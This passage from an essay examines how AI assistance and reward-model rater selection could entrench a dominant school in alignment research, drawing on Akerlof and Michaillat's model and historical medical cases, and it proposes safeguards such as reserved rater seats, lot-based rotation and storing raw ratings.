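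Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. That could reinforce a school's dominance, because project leaders choose and train newcomers. Data availability seems to explain much of the narrowing in research topics, since AI users gathered in areas that already had plenty of data. In alignment research, this would favour topics with established benchmarks.

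The narrowing is small, however, and Hao and colleagues can't be sure that AI caused it. Most of the period they studied also came before today's language models. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, had the opposite effect. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. AlphaFold2 supplied the data that the neglected proteins had lacked. AI that makes proofs easier to produce could help the formal school in the same way, so AI doesn't have to favour the largest school.

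### Failed predictions and new models

Alignment research gets new evidence quickly, which is one reason for optimism. Companies release new models every few months, and a method that stops working on them should lose support. The empirical school is especially exposed to this because it makes many testable predictions. Astronomy shows how fast a field can change once it has a strong test. Copernicus's Sun-centred theory, published in 1543, won few converts for decades but spread rapidly after Galileo used telescopes to observe Venus and the moons of Jupiter.

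Medicine provides less encouraging examples. As Akerlof and Michaillat recount, a French doctor found in the 1830s that pneumonia patients who were bled early had a 76% higher death rate than those bled later. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1909. A 1961 study found that radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than milder surgery. Radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968. A randomised trial did not confirm the study's finding until 1981.

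In both cases, good evidence existed, but senior doctors promoted newcomers for their skill in the accepted treatment. Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Still, a developer could easily make the same mistake by hiring new raters based on how well they agree with the current ones.

The later evidence against a majority arrives, the stronger it must be to stop the majority from growing. In the simple model with an exponent of 2, a 60% majority stops growing if the evidence favours the other side by a factor of 1.5. After three rounds, when the majority has reached 96%, the factor has to be about 26. If the decisive failures come as late as conceptual researchers fear, few raters may be left to take the strongest evidence seriously when it arrives.

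### Safeguards

Reserving seats for each school prevents its current share from determining its future share. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, drawing half of the evaluators from each paradigm cancels out their biases. Better candidates in the earlier example would then get tenure 50% of the time and Worse candidates 45%, so the Better paradigm would grow from any starting share. A token seat wouldn't be enough, because the Better side needs more than 24% of the evaluators in that example to grow.

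The school should also choose who fills its seats. The Association for Heterodox Economics nominated several people for the 2014 British panel, and the organisers appointed none of them. But guaranteed seats could sustain a school even after the evidence weighs against it, so they need an expiry date and outside critics, as separate reward models do.

Changing the pool on a schedule may do nothing on its own to weaken a dominant school. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the retirement rate has no effect on which paradigm wins, because both paradigms lose members at the same rate. The British panels changed between assessments, but the Royal Economic Society kept its role in choosing them. New raters help only if someone other than the current raters selects them, for example by drawing lots among each school's nominees. A fixed schedule would at least make it harder for a developer to replace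 raters whenever it disliked their scores.

A developer could also keep some raters who learned the field without AI-produced work. This will become harder as AI does more of the research, and raters who avoided all of it would soon be out of date, so they may be more useful for comparison. If they score the same outputs differently from other raters in their school, AI-produced work may be changing the school's standards, though differences in age or experience could also explain the gap. The other raters could record their scores before seeing any AI assessment, which prevents the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe.

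The easiest safeguard is to store the raw ratings, along with each rater's school and written reasons. A developer who later decided that 6:3:1 was the wrong balance could then refit the reward model with equal weights. They could also train a new reward model on the first year's ratings alone and compare its rankings with the current model's. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though it might only mean that the raters' judgment had improved.

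It would also help to keep the rejected outputs and earlier versions of the policy, in case the current policy no longer writes theorems. But the developer can't learn from old scores what formal researchers would think of a system built after they gave those scores. To find out, it needs formal researchers who still work in the field, and it may have to pay for their positions.
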